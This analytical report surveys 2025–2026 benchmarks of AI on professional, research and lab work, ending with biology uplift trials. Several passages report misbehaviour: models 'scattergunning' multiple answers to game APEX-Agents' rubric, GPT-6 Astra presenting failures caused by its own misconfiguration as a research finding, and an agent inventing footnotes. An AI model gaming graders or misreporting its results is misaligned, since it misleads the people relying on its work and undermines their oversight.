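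In June 2026 Artificial Analysis tried to supply the missing comparison. The second version of its GDPval-AA test set the scale so that professionals' deliverables scored roughly 1,000 points, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, objected that the test still used AI judges and that the basis for the human rating was unclear, according to Blockchain News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions*.

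The published numbers partly support that objection. In OpenAI's July table, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 962 points on this scale, just below the professionals, which implies it would beat them about 45% of the time. In April, OpenAI had reported a win-or-tie rate of 67.3% for the same model. GPT-5.5 had 1,494 points, which implies it would win about 94% of the time, but its win-or-tie rate was 84.9%. Ties might explain the gap for Gemini, but excluding them would widen the gap for GPT-5.5. The two tests also gave the models different tools, so the difference may not be entirely due to the judges. Still, a rating from AI judges can't be converted into a success rate against professionals. Version 2.1 anchors its scale to an AI model instead of to people.

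*One Capability or Many?* looked for common factors behind models' scores on many benchmarks. GDPval ratings were strongly associated with a factor for practical, multi-step work (a loading of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match) and only weakly with one for academic knowledge (0.13). A model's exam results are therefore a poor guide to how it will rank on assignments like GDPval's.

### Finding the right file

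GDPval gives the model the files it needs and little else, while APEX-Agents, which the data company Mercor released in January 2026, requires the model to search for them. Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents* describes 480 tasks, divided equally between investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, in 33 simulated workplaces that average more than 160 files each. People with five to ten years at leading firms built them. One task is to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, in a file system that also contains another client's documents and the privacy laws of other countries. The tasks take an expert about two hours on average.

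An automated judge marks the answer against an expert's rubric. The headline score, Pass@1, is the share of tasks on which the model meets every criterion in a single attempt. The best model at launch scored 24.0%, according to *APEX-Agents* (2026), and by February Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30%. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% on GDPval dates from the same month. The gap between the two scores doesn't reflect clutter alone. Mercor had also revised its tasks to make them harder for models, and meeting every criterion is a different test from matching one professional's work.

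Mercor later found that models had learned to exploit the rubric. Its criteria checked only whether the right information was present, so a model could gain marks by giving several answers to a question with only one correct answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning" and observe that a banker doesn't usually submit separate versions of a calculation for the mean and the median. A judge comparing two complete deliverables would be more likely to notice the extra answers.

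The September revision gives no credit for hedged answers. It also cut the set to 240 tasks and added information to the files so that each task has one clear answer. Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68.6%, and by late October Mercor listed Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4%, plus or minus 4.3 points. Models have improved, but by less than the rise from 30% suggests, because Bennett and colleagues say the clearer tasks raised scores overall.

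Some of the remaining failures look more like carelessness than lack of knowledge. GPT-5.6 Sol searched the emails and other messages in only about 15% of its runs, although it had been told they might contain relevant information. When it did search, its scores were much higher. Reliability is another weakness. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model in September, solved 56.3% of the tasks on all four attempts. An employer who can't tell good attempts from bad ones would care more about that figure than about the score for a single attempt.

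As with Humanity's Last Exam, a high score can't show that an AI system matches experts unless experts are scored too. Working bankers and lawyers might score 70% or 95% against the same rubrics.

### What a single assignment leaves out

Brand and Burnham's main criticism of GDPval is that its tasks are self-contained and one-shot. The model gets a complete brief, works alone and hands in its files. It can't ask what the client wants, show a draft or respond to feedback, and it doesn't have to consider a company's policies or other work in progress. They expect models with higher scores to be more useful, but mainly as assistants on isolated tasks. They argue that even a model with a perfect score would change professional jobs without fully automating them, with people spending less time producing work and more time delegating it and checking the results. In February 2026, the best system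 passed only 4% of the complete projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI concede much of this. They write that GDPval excludes manual work and tasks that need extensive tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication between people, and that working out what to do is often a large part of a real job. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

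However, many real assignments do come with clear instructions, particularly those that a manager gives to a junior colleague. Judges from the relevant occupations rated 89% of GDPval's requests as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. GDPval is a fair test of such assignments, and current models do very well on it. It doesn't measure how much of an occupation consists of them. The public tasks cover 208 of the 1,470 work tasks in the US government's list, or about 14%, and *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that five public examples per occupation are too few to be representative.

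The tasks are also becoming outdated. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of them assume a date that has passed. One task is to analyse the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier for a model that can look up what happened.

Snorkel AI's GDPWorks, which *Joules-to-GDP* introduced in October 2026, is meant to fix several of these problems. It has 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval doesn't cover, such as bioinformatics and environmental science, with source material from 2026. The median task takes an expert an estimated 4.0 hours, compared with 2.34 for GDPval, and has six reference files instead of one. Each task also comes with a deliverable by an expert working with AI, so researchers can compare a model with professionals who use AI as well as with those who don't. However, the tasks still start from a written request, and *Joules-to-GDP* reports its results on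 GDPval's original 220 tasks, not on the new ones.

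## Complete projects judged by whether a client or employer would accept them

GDPval's judges compare single deliverables, such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. Freelance clients often commission larger projects, such as a set of floor plans with matching 3D images, and they can't use one part if another is wrong. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI launched in October 2025, tests AI systems on complete projects of this kind.

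### How the Remote Labor Index works

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to carry it out and the professional's finished work. The team recruited 358 freelancers through the hiring site Upwork, where they had worked an average of 2,341 hours, and bought samples of their past work. A few dozen projects came from elsewhere, mostly from work the team found online and got permission to use.

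The median project took the professionals 11.5 hours, and a few very long ones raise the average to 28.9. The median price was $200 and the average $633. The average price divided by the average time is about $22 an hour, so the human baseline is experienced freelancers working at ordinary market rates, not leading specialists.

Three reviewers independently judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the professional's, and the majority decides. Mazeika and colleagues first tried writing a rubric for each project, but found that work could meet the listed criteria and still fall below professional standards, particularly in design. Reviewers therefore judge the work as a whole. They spend about 11 minutes on each comparison. Unlike GDPval's judges, they know which files are the professional's.

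The reviewers agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they judge reliably, because nearly all the AI work fails. Two reviewers who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Their comparisons between two AI systems are more informative. Reviewers gave the same verdict in 56.9% of those, against 33% by chance, and preferred opposite systems in only 5.9%. Mazeika and colleagues also audited every piece of AI work that the reviewers had passed, which guards against scores that are too high but can't catch good work that reviewers wrongly rejected.

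A competent freelancer would also score below 100% on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The leaderboard has no entry for a second freelancer working from the same briefs, but as on GDPval, two equally good people would each sometimes lose to the other. An AI system could therefore match human freelancers while scoring well below 100%.

The selection of projects probably affects the score in both directions. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that involves dealing with the client or belonging to a team, which would probably be harder for AI systems working alone. But programming is one of AI's strongest fields, and they left out back-end software development because reviewers can't easily examine it in a web browser. They keep 230 projects private so that developers can't train models on them, so outsiders can't inspect most of the briefs. Epoch AI labels the *Remote Labor Index* page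 in its benchmark catalogue "Not enough info".

### From 2.5% to 15.8% in nine months

The best system in October 2025 was Manus, an AI agent that passed six of the 240 projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had passed about 38.

| System | Result published | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | Earlier in 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
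| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |

Scale AI gives no margin of error. If we treat the projects as a random sample of similar work, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 21% for Fable 5 and from about 1% to 5% for Manus. Chance can't explain the rise from Manus to Fable 5, but it could explain the gap between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported a slightly different figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, in early July. Fable 5 was still first on Scale AI's leaderboard later that month. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so 15.8% is probably too low an estimate for the best current systems.

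The test setup changed as well as the models between the first score and the latest. In 2025 each system had a budget of $30 per project and worked through one of two general-purpose scaffolds. For the July tests, the Center for AI Safety ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex CLI, the coding agents that the two companies sell, and added a tool for clicking and typing in desktop programs. Each model got a Linux computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a powerful graphics processor when the work required one. The budget rose to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run.

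The Center also added a second AI agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own output. The critic opens the finished files, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief, and the first agent revises its work until the critic accepts it or the money runs out. The Center reports that the critic improves results.

The July update doesn't score older models in the new set-up, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 2.5% came from better models. An earlier result suggests that the scaffold can matter a good deal. In 2025 GPT-5 passed four projects when it worked through text commands and two when it operated a graphical desktop, though these numbers are tiny. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 can be compared more directly, since both ran in Claude Code with the same tools, and Fable 5 passed nearly twice as many projects. The improved set-up is still the fairer test of what AI can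 do today, because it's closer to how people use these systems.

It is less clear whether Fable 5 would save a client money. If it spent its full $150 limit on every project, the client would pay about $950 for each acceptable result (150 ÷ 0.158), compared with an average of $633 for the freelancers. Actual spending must have been lower, because the Center set the limit high enough for most projects to finish before reaching it. Mazeika and colleagues measure savings by "autoflation", the fall in the total cost of the 240 projects if the client always uses the cheapest acceptable version. This measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of finding out which attempts failed. The projects that AI completes may also be less valuable. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, which accounted for only 1.2% of the total price.

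### What goes wrong

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written reasons from about 400 evaluations of the 2025 systems. They classed 45.6% of the AI's deliverables as poor quality and 35.7% as incomplete. Another 17.6% had corrupted or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent, as when a house looked different from one view to the next. A single deliverable could have several of these faults. Some would be obvious to any client, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

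The few successes included creating sound effects for a retro video game, separating a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designing logos, writing reports and making interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check and fix their own work, especially when checking requires examining a building from several angles or playing a game.

The July systems made subtler mistakes. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs were crudely rounded. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of the room, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was malformed and had no surface textures. The Center presents three example deliverables from Fable 5 and says a client would accept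 none of them as finished work. Udari Sehwag, one of the index's developers, similarly says in HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds* that a client won't pay for a beautiful window design if the dimensions are wrong.

The fake bathroom picture also shows why it's hard to use AI as a judge. The Center built an automated judge that opens both sets of files in the right applications and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. It set the judge's threshold so that the scores for four earlier systems matched the human verdicts, which averaged 3.3%. On newer models, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human reviewers passed 6.25% and 8.33%. The automated scores are two to three times the human ones, and both are above the human-judged score of the much stronger Fable 5.

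The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It can therefore help developers see which of two systems is better, but not how many projects either could complete. According to the Center, the judge makes mistakes because judging a project takes the same software skills that the AI workers lack. To catch the fake, the judge would have to open the 3D project and look at its geometry. If so, more polished work would fool the judge more often, which fits with its being accurate for the older models but not for the newer ones.

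Longer projects were no harder for AI. The Center grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professional, and each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as that time increased. This is surprising, because a longer project offers more chances to make a mistake. It also means the Center can't summarize a model's performance on these projects with a "time horizon", the length of task (in human hours) that a model can reliably complete. That measure works well in programming.

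The Center's explanation is that the kind of work matters more than its length. A trained musician can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but the models still can't, while they can produce in minutes some digital art and code that would take a person hours. Length might still matter within one field. If the long projects include more programming and the short ones more music, the differences between fields could hide the effect. Each model also had only 15 to 38 successes across all the groups, so the test would miss a moderate decline.

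### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

Freelancers usually get a brief, but employees also have to know how their organisation likes things done. Epoch AI has tried to test AI systems under those conditions, starting with three tasks from the job of one researcher, Anson Ho. AI agents failed at all three, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model, but many of the new version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article, but after two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Ho thought he would be better off starting again.

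The third task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs into Epoch's newsletter and website, which takes Ho about two hours. ChatGPT Atlas, an AI-equipped web browser, transferred the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than 10,000 subscribers. Ho estimated a 50% chance that AI could do the website task by late 2027, the copying task by mid-2028 and the article task by around the end of 2028.

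In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get, and had one attempt at each task without human help. Two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% on the rubrics. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

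Work that scores 65% can be further from acceptable than it sounds, because the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run, and designing those experiments takes most of the skill.

A single error can also invalidate all the work that depends on it. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output length too low, and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That conclusion would have been wrong even if the code and write-up had no other errors, and a colleague who didn't check the limit could easily have believed it.

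Other faults can't be fixed by adding the missing third. When Epoch asked for a graphic and supplied many examples of its house style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart so crowded that readers would have struggled to find the point. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one. An editor would have to redesign the crowded chart from scratch, which takes much longer than correcting a wrong number.

Artificial Analysis built the benchmark AA-Briefcase from projects that would take weeks, with source material scattered across thousands of messages, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

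Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 makes an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task lowered the published average, since it left only tasks that the models still fail. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks that models can do, its score could stay near 65% for years while AI does more and more of the work. The list of dropped tasks would then be a better record of progress than the score.

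Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's index of general capability.

These tests cover a small number of tasks at one research organisation, whose staff have unusual jobs. They're also stricter in one way than real employment, because a new employee can ask questions and revise a draft after feedback. An AI system that fails on the first attempt might succeed after two rounds of comments, though a manager would have to spend time writing them. The results show that current models can't do this work unsupervised, but not how much time they could save staff who worked with them.

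### Code that a maintainer would merge

Most large software projects have maintainers, who decide whether to merge a proposed change into the shared code. They may reject a change that works because it's hard to read, duplicates existing code or will cause trouble later. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score in Anthropic's November comparison, at 49.1%.

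An earlier version of FrontierCode also judged models' code by production standards. On its hardest set of problems, Fable 5 scored 29.3%, Opus 4.8 13.4% and GPT-5.5 5.7%, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. The two versions use different problems, so the rise from 29.3% to 49.1% doesn't measure progress. But the three models rank in the same order as on the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5 scored roughly twice as high as Opus 4.8 on both benchmarks.

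A score of about half is much higher than any on the Remote Labor Index, as we might expect when the whole product is text and an agent can run its own work to check that it functions. But maintainers would still reject about half of the best model's changes. Passing automated tests is a lower bar than being accepted by the people who will maintain the code.

### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index disagree

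In February 2026 the best score on GDPval was 74%, and the best on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%. Different models earned those scores, but the gap was just as wide for GPT-5.2 alone, which won or tied 71% of its GDPval comparisons and passed at most 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects. The scoring method doesn't explain the gap either, since both tests give the AI credit for matching the professional's work.

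The largest cause is probably what the AI has to produce. GDPval's deliverables are often documents, spreadsheets or slides, and Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks as writing, web search and administrative work that many professions share. They designed their own index to include much more design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Many of the projects that AI did complete in 2025 consisted of text, code or a single image, which supports this explanation. An accountant's work is more like the tasks in GDPval and an animator's is more like those in the index, so neither score applies to office work in general.

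Many of the freelance projects also require skill with graphical software. A model can build a spreadsheet by writing code, but to fix the timing of an animation it has to watch the result and adjust it. Models were poor at this in early 2026. Ho's article cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the tasks models could manage were 40 to 100 times shorter when the work involved operating a computer by sight. A model that could handle five hours of a person's coding work might handle only three minutes of work that depends on seeing the screen. Progress in this skill would help with many kinds of project, and may be one reason scores on the index rose so quickly by July.

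The freelance projects typically took longer than GDPval's tasks, but length doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, because models did not do much better on the shorter freelance projects. The number of separate files that have to be right may matter more.

Missing context explains little of this gap because, as Brand and Burnham point out, the freelance projects are also well defined and relatively self-contained. Context matters more on AA-Briefcase and in Epoch's tests, where the model has to find the relevant facts or infer a house style from examples.

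The two benchmarks also apply different standards. On GDPval, the AI can win because the person's work was weak. On the Remote Labor Index, the professional's work has already passed a quality check, and the AI's work has to be good enough for a client to accept. This makes the index harder, but it seems unlikely to explain most of the gap of about 70 percentage points. Even GPT-5's losing work on GDPval was mostly usable, whereas Mazeika and colleagues found that more than a third of the AI's freelance deliverables were incomplete.

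## Research work compared with that of researchers

Epoch AI's tests on its own work mixed research judgement with coding, writing and web search. *TasteVal*, which P-Zero Research published in October 2026, tests judgement separately by giving the coding to another AI system.

### How TasteVal measures research judgement

AI researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to pick interesting problems, design good experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* covers only the design and interpretation of experiments. Each of its eight tasks is a machine learning problem, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts, and the goal is to get the best possible score on a hidden test set.

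In P-Zero, the person or model being tested describes one experiment at a time in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs the experiment on a single high-end graphics chip and reports the results without suggesting what to try next. The agent isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model. Each person or model gets 40 hours of computing time and up to 120 hours of elapsed time. The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. After their paid preparation, they had to design experiments and interpret results without AI.

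The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the experts needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. P-Zero also compares final results, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best human attempt gets 1.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
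| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |

Opus 5.5 matched the experts with less than half the computing time, and it is the only model in the table whose interval is entirely above 1. Its lead in final results was much smaller, at 14%. The intervals are wide because a model's multiplier can be many times higher on one task than on another.

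These results are more impressive than they look because the human baseline is demanding. P-Zero compares the average of each model's six runs on a task with the best human attempt, out of three on average. If a model were exactly as good as the experts, a single run would beat the best of three human attempts only a quarter of the time. The speed comparison is stricter still, because P-Zero uses the time of whichever expert reached each score first. A model with a multiplier of 1 is therefore probably better than a typical member of this group. But with only about three people per task, the group may not have included the best researchers in each area.

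The models were also far cheaper. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, including salary and computing. P-Zero suggests the models might do better still with a budget as large as the experts'.

### Where the models' judgement was weaker

The models were worse than the experts at telling real improvements from chance. Training the same system twice gives slightly different scores, so a small improvement may be luck. In the records that P-Zero reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any gain that fell within it. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

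P-Zero also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and none contained a component that P-Zero's AI classifier labeled as new. The experts' submissions didn't contain one either, which weakens this as evidence that AI falls short of experts. With only forty hours of computing, trying a new idea may not be worth the risk.

All eight tasks provide a quick, reliable score, which real research problems often lack. When P-Zero withheld the score and the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not attempt this version, and they might have slowed down just as much.

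### OpenAI's record of its own agents

AI companies can also count how often their agents succeed at real research tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

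Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks that involved writing model-serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. TechRadar's summary of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing 75% of the model-serving tasks. That overstates the failures, because OpenAI's 25% counts only unaided successes, and some of the other tasks may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in.

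OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), explains the basic method, which OpenAI updated for the November comparison. In September, an automated judge decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which can change the success rate considerably. If 20 of 100 tasks are uncertain and 37 of the other 80 succeed, the reported rate is 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%.

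Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and they presumably avoid those they expect an agent to fail, so the 46% applies only to delegated tasks of that length. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so some of the rise since March could come from choosing tasks that agents are more likely to complete. If researchers have been delegating harder tasks, the rise understates how much the agents have improved.

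OpenAI doesn't say how often its researchers would have succeeded at the same tasks. Some research tasks fail no matter who attempts them, so a perfect score may be impossible. The data are still valuable because, unlike most benchmarks, they come from work that people wanted done. They are good evidence that the agents can't yet be relied on to do most half-day tasks unsupervised, even at the company that built them.

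In September OpenAI said it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system that finishes 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided still needs a lot of direction. OpenAI reported the same month that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in that range had needed at least one human intervention.

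The writer Ramez Naam thinks company data show that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do. Figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that the longest tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time would take a person about 12 minutes. An extrapolation from benchmarks would put that limit at almost 27 hours. Like Hong and colleagues, Naam blames benchmarks' bias toward work that is easy to grade.

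That is probably part of the explanation, but the 80% threshold makes the gap look especially large. If a quarter of researchers' requests are too vague or impossible to carry out, no agent will reach 80% at any task length. The 12-minute figure may therefore reflect the quality of the requests as well as the ability of the agents.

Agents that fail half the time can still be very useful if their failures do little harm and are easy to spot. In OpenAI's survey of 101 staff, the median respondent to a hypothetical question said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep access to the best agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

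Heavier use of agents also doesn't necessarily mean more research. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's charts show researchers' use of agents rising roughly tenfold since July while the number of experiments per researcher barely increased. The commenter saw this as a reason to doubt METR's estimate that AI is greatly speeding up progress at Anthropic. But a shortage of computing power could have held down the number of experiments, and each experiment might have become more useful.

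### Choosing the next laboratory experiment

In biology, a poorly chosen experiment can waste weeks and use up material that is hard to replace. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested whether AI agents could choose experiments well, using real records from drug discovery and genomics. In each of the 20 tasks, the agent sees the records a laboratory had when it faced a decision, but not what the laboratory concluded or did next. The agent must commit to a next step, which is marked against a rubric of 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's own decision.

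GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The five agents tested were much better at understanding past experiments than at choosing new ones. On average they met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but 21% of those for making a choice or a ranking. No agent met any of the thirteen criteria about which experiment should come first.

One task involved four compounds that kill cells. One of them strongly activated a signalling pathway within 15 minutes, but the records did not show whether the pathway caused the cells to die or was just activated along the way. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out, then ranked it second.

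Reilly and colleagues then added a one-sentence hint to this task: "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander." With the hint, GPT-6 Astra put the right experiment first and met 15 of the 20 criteria, up from 4. With hints on four other tasks, it also reached the same decision as the laboratory, though its overall score on one of them rose only from 35% to 40%.

The hints contained no biology, so the model must already have had the knowledge it needed. But the people who wrote them knew the answer, and a good biologist would have had to recognise the importance of distinguishing a cause from something that merely accompanies it. The hints therefore supplied much of the judgement that the test was meant to measure. Their effect suggests that an expert could get far better work from the model with very little effort, while a novice might not know which hint to give.

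It's less clear how far the agents are from expert level. Reilly and colleagues give scores for five agents but none for biologists. A competent biologist from another laboratory might disagree with some of the original decisions and would lose marks for doing so. The tasks may also be unusually hard for AI, because the team reworked any that an AI solver passed easily. Their company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce more such tasks for partners, so it has a commercial reason to show that models need them.

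### Reading raw laboratory data

Choosing an experiment also depends on reading the last one correctly. Another LabBench task asked agents to choose between two ways of cutting DNA into fragments, using graphs of the fragment sizes. All five agents picked the method whose graph peaked at a slightly larger size. They overlooked a broad shoulder on that graph, caused by DNA the enzyme had failed to cut.

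OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a larger test of this skill, BioBasicsBench, in November 2026. It has 100 routine tasks, which OpenAI developed from real experiments with Ligo, an enzyme design company. According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), agents have to interpret images of gels, plates of bacterial colonies, microscope pictures and instrument readings. Earlier benchmarks often used figures from published papers, which are much easier to read because scientists choose their clearest images. Everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some areas.

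Better analysis would speed up laboratory science only to a limited extent, because cells grow at their own pace, as Reilly and colleagues point out. Suppose an experiment takes nine weeks to run and one week to analyse. An AI system that did the analysis instantly would shorten the work by 10%, while one that chose experiments well enough to need only half as many would shorten it by 50%. Choosing experiments well, the skill that agents lack on LabBench, would therefore save the most time.

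### Is judgement the common weakness?

In several of these mistakes, the model did not check what else could have produced a result. GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low in Epoch's test and reported the resulting failures as a finding. Fable 5.1 accepted small gains without testing whether they were due to chance, and all five agents on LabBench chose the larger peak. Experienced researchers learn to look for other explanations partly because their own experiments have misled them, and published papers seldom describe those episodes.

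Yet other results don't fit the idea that AI lacks research judgement. Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal, which consists entirely of designing experiments and interpreting the results. OpenAI's agents did best at watching training runs for problems and much worse at writing a certain kind of code. AI has also proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades.

Feedback may explain some of the difference. On TasteVal, Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 experiments per run and saw a score after each one it submitted, so it could recover from a bad choice. On LabBench, each agent had to commit to an answer without seeing any experiment's result. Mathematicians or software can check a proof before anyone relies on it, though mistakes still get through. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next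 day because of a sign error. If feedback is the main factor, AI should do worst where experiments are slow and few, as they are in much of biology. Nobody has tested this directly by giving experts and models the same problems with and without feedback.

Discoveries, like OpenAI's proofs, also reveal little about how often a system fails. When OpenAI published examples of GPT-5 helping scientists, it called them "curated illustrations" and said they were not a systematic sample. A model could produce several important results a year and still choose the wrong experiment most of the time, if people or software could pick out its successes.

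In interviews for the November report, OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". When asked about specific ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

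## Trials of whether AI help gives novices expert results in biology

A lack of expertise has long been one of the main barriers to making biological weapons, so researchers use uplift trials to study how much novices can achieve with an AI model when no expert is there to write hints for it.

### How an uplift trial works

In a typical trial, researchers recruit people with similar backgrounds and divide them into two groups, ideally at random so that one group is unlikely to be more able from the start. One group can use AI and the internet, and the other can use only the internet. Both attempt the same tasks, and the difference between their results is the uplift.

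Testing a model alone doesn't measure how much it helps novices. Suppose a model gets 50% on a test when researchers give it the questions directly. Novices who copy its answers will also get about 50%. Novices who ask vague questions, or who reject good answers because they can't recognise them, might get only 20%. If they would have got 20% from web searches, the uplift is zero. In a laboratory, novices also have to carry out the advice by hand. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the largest laboratory trial, writes for METR (2026) that such trials measure the combination of a model's maximum capability and people's ability to use it.

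AI can greatly improve novices' results and still leave them far below expert level. If it raises their success rate from 2% to 8%, the rate has quadrupled, but trained biologists might succeed 90% of the time. To find out whether novices with AI match experts, researchers need an expert baseline as well as a group of novices without AI.

### Novices with AI on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues, from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, published a study with both in February 2026. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks that need only a computer, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The novices with AI could consult several models from mid-2025, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers.

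Novices with AI were roughly three and a half times as accurate as those without, at just over 17% compared with about 5%. The headline result puts the increase at 4.16 times (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group. The effect is large, and chance is a very unlikely explanation for it.

The novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while the virologists had averaged about 22%. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, while experts scored 31%. On the fourth test, which covered molecular biology, the novices with AI scored 25.3% and the experts 32.5%.

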